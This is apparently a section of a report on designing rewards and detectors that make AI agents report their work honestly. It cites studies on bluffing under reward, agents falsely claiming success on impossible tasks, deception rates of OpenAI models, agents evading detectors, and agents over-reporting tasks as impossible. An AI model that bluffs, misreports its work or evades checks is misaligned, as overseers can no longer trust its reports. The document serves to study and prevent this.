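In one report, an agent claimed that a list had "infinite scroll", although users had to press a "Load more" button. The detector flagged the discrepancy, but the baseline didn't. In another report, the agent said that an installation command had created a file. The log showed that the file hadn't existed before and that the command had succeeded. The detector flagged the claim because nobody had checked for the file afterward, but the researchers had accepted the file's creation as a normal effect of the command.

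That disagreement counted as a detector error, so the score depends on the researchers' own labels, with no outside reference. They also designed the detector around their own error categories, and they acknowledge that the labels and the detector may share mistakes. False claims that nobody extracted for labeling don't count as misses, so the true recall could be lower. The result is good evidence that the detector applies this team's standard consistently, but weaker evidence that it would agree with another team or work on private company code.

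### How verdicts can enter a reward

In training, a developer could give one point for each supported claim and subtract one for each contradicted claim. It is harder to score an undecidable claim, such as "I emailed the finance team" when the mail server's log is missing.

The developer should leave a claim out of the score if nobody can check it. Scoring it as true would reward the agent for making such claims, and training would make them more common. Scoring it as false would penalize accurate reports when the records that would confirm them are lost, and the agent might learn to leave its emails out of the report.

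The VeriCUA verifier can abstain for this reason. On three sets of tasks, it reached a verdict in 70% to 82% of cases and was right in 89% to 95% of those. Sun and colleagues count an abstention as a failure when they compute overall accuracy, which they say favors a conservative selection of successful runs. That is reasonable for choosing training examples, because the only loss is some good runs. In a reward for reports, counting abstentions as failures would penalize the agent when evidence is unavailable.

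Leaving undecidable claims unscored isn't perfectly neutral either, because penalties for false claims can push reports toward vagueness. An agent with a 40% chance of being right loses 0.2 points on average by making a checkable claim and nothing by writing something vague. A developer can counter this by deciding in advance which questions every report must answer. If the complete log shows that the agent never ran the tests, the developer can also penalize "All 212 tests pass" as unsupported, whether or not the tests would pass.

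A reward for correct answers has a similar weakness, because it also rewards lucky guesses. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that lifts cups to find a hidden object. When two cups remain, a guess is right half the time. The paper's training software calculates which answers are still consistent with the evidence, and it penalizes an early guess even if the guess is correct. On three benchmarks, the trained agents answered with sufficient evidence in 51%, 12% and 74% of episodes, up from 8%, 0.4% and 36% before training. The method also used less computing time than a reward from a judge model, but it needs a simulator that can calculate exactly what the evidence implies, which is rarely possible for office work.

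A training reward should score the task and the report separately. Suppose an agent gets one point only if it completes the task and reports accurately. If it fails the task, it gets nothing whatever it writes, so the reward gives it no reason to admit the failure. With separate scores, the environment state determines the task score, and an agent that failed still gets more for an accurate report than for a false one. The developer can also see whether a rising total comes from better work or better reporting.

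OpenAI's confessions, described in the previous section, follow this principle. According to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, the reward depends on whether the confession is complete as well as accurate, so leaving out a violation also lowers the reward. Yang and colleagues warn that training against an imperfect detector may teach agents to evade it. Such training could encourage more claims like the 63 that their detector missed.

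### When a reward teaches bluffing

Some claims can be refuted but never fully confirmed. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, study what happens when a reward pays for them anyway. In one of their tasks, a model has to judge whether a short Python function is correct. It can answer "buggy" and give an input on which the function fails, which a program can confirm. It can also answer "correct", which no finite set of tests can confirm. The reward is

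- b for "correct", without any check
- r for "buggy" with an input that does make the function fail
- 0 for "buggy" with an input that doesn't.

On a buggy function, "correct" is a bluff that always pays b. If the model finds a valid input with probability q, an honest attempt pays qr on average. The training method, GRPO, compares several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The simplest prediction is therefore that honesty survives if

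qr / b > 1.

With r = 1 and b = 0.5, a model that finds a valid input 70% of the time has a ratio of 1.4 and should stay honest. If it finds one only 40% of the time, the ratio is 0.8 and the model should learn to bluff.

As predicted, no run that started with a ratio above 1 ended in a collapse of honesty, across seven conditions covering a logic task, two code models and school math. The prediction was less reliable below 1, where some runs that started slightly under the threshold also stayed honest because practice raised q. To isolate this effect, the researchers compared the real checker with a lottery that gave rewards whether or not the model's evidence was valid, with the same average reward at the start. In nine matched pairs below the threshold, five runs with the checker ended honest, while all nine lottery runs collapsed. The "race" in the paper's title refers to the model's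 need to get better at finding evidence before bluffing replaces its attempts.

Two complications come from the functions that really are correct. Training on them rewards the answer "correct", and some of that effect carries over to the buggy functions. The full condition for one training step to increase honesty is

q̃r / b > 1 + κ,

where q̃ is the success rate on questions to which the model still gives both answers, and κ is the pull from the correct functions. This pull is strong at first and then fades. At a starting ratio of 1.25, both code models became almost completely dishonest before they began to recover, and they were still recovering when training ended. A developer who stopped such a run early could wrongly conclude that the reward teaches bluffing.

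Setting the reward for "buggy" too high causes the opposite error. At a ratio of 3, the two code models recognized only 45% and 52% of the correct functions as correct, down from 80% and 74% before this training. At a ratio of 2, they did about as well as before.

Bottman and Oblomkov suggest starting with a high reward for verified evidence and reducing it once the model has improved. On the harder version of the logic task, a model trained this way stayed at least 67% honest in three runs. When the same model trained with the lower reward from the start, its honesty fell to between 4% and 15% and recovered to at most 47% by the end.

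Like the claim "correct", "nothing else calls the old function" can be refuted by one counterexample, here a remaining call, but no search can fully confirm it. A developer who rewards this claim whenever no check contradicts it should give a clearly larger reward when the agent finds and reports a remaining call. The exact thresholds may not carry over, because the models had only 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, training lasted at most 200 steps, and many of the results near the threshold rest on a single run.

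### Training on tasks that nobody can complete

Developers can also reward an agent directly for admitting failure. For GPT-5, OpenAI created tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded the model for saying that it couldn't complete them. The tasks came in three kinds:

- **Coding with an obstacle:** for example, the agent had no network access, or the task was far too large.
- **Broken tools:** a tool such as the web browser was disabled or returned error codes.
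- **Missing input:** the user asked about an image, for instance, but the image wasn't there.

Because the developer created the obstacle, it already knows that a claim of full success is false, so checking the claim takes far less work than investigating an ordinary failed task.

| Test | OpenAI o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers, coding | 47% | 17% |
| Deceptive answers, broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% |
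| Deceptive answers, missing images | 87% | 9% |
| Unanswerable questions that the model declined to answer (AbstentionBench) | 44% | 53% |

The improvement was large on the first three tests, which closely resemble the training tasks. It was much smaller on AbstentionBench, an outside collection of flawed or unanswerable questions, which suggests that the training carried over only partly. The two models also differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the change came from this training.

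In a sample of conversations representative of real use, a monitor that reads the models' reasoning flagged 4.8% of o3's answers as deceptive and 2.1% of GPT-5 Thinking's. OpenAI estimated that 81% of such flags were correct and that the monitor caught 84% of deceptive answers.

These models are no longer current, but OpenAI kept testing this way. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) includes the same deception tests and two more. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also changed how it grades answers during reinforcement learning. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol, though those flags cover more than false reports.

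Training on impossible tasks, like rewarding "buggy" too highly, may lead an agent to give up on tasks it could complete. A developer should mix in solvable tasks that look just as difficult and count how often the agent wrongly reports that they are impossible.
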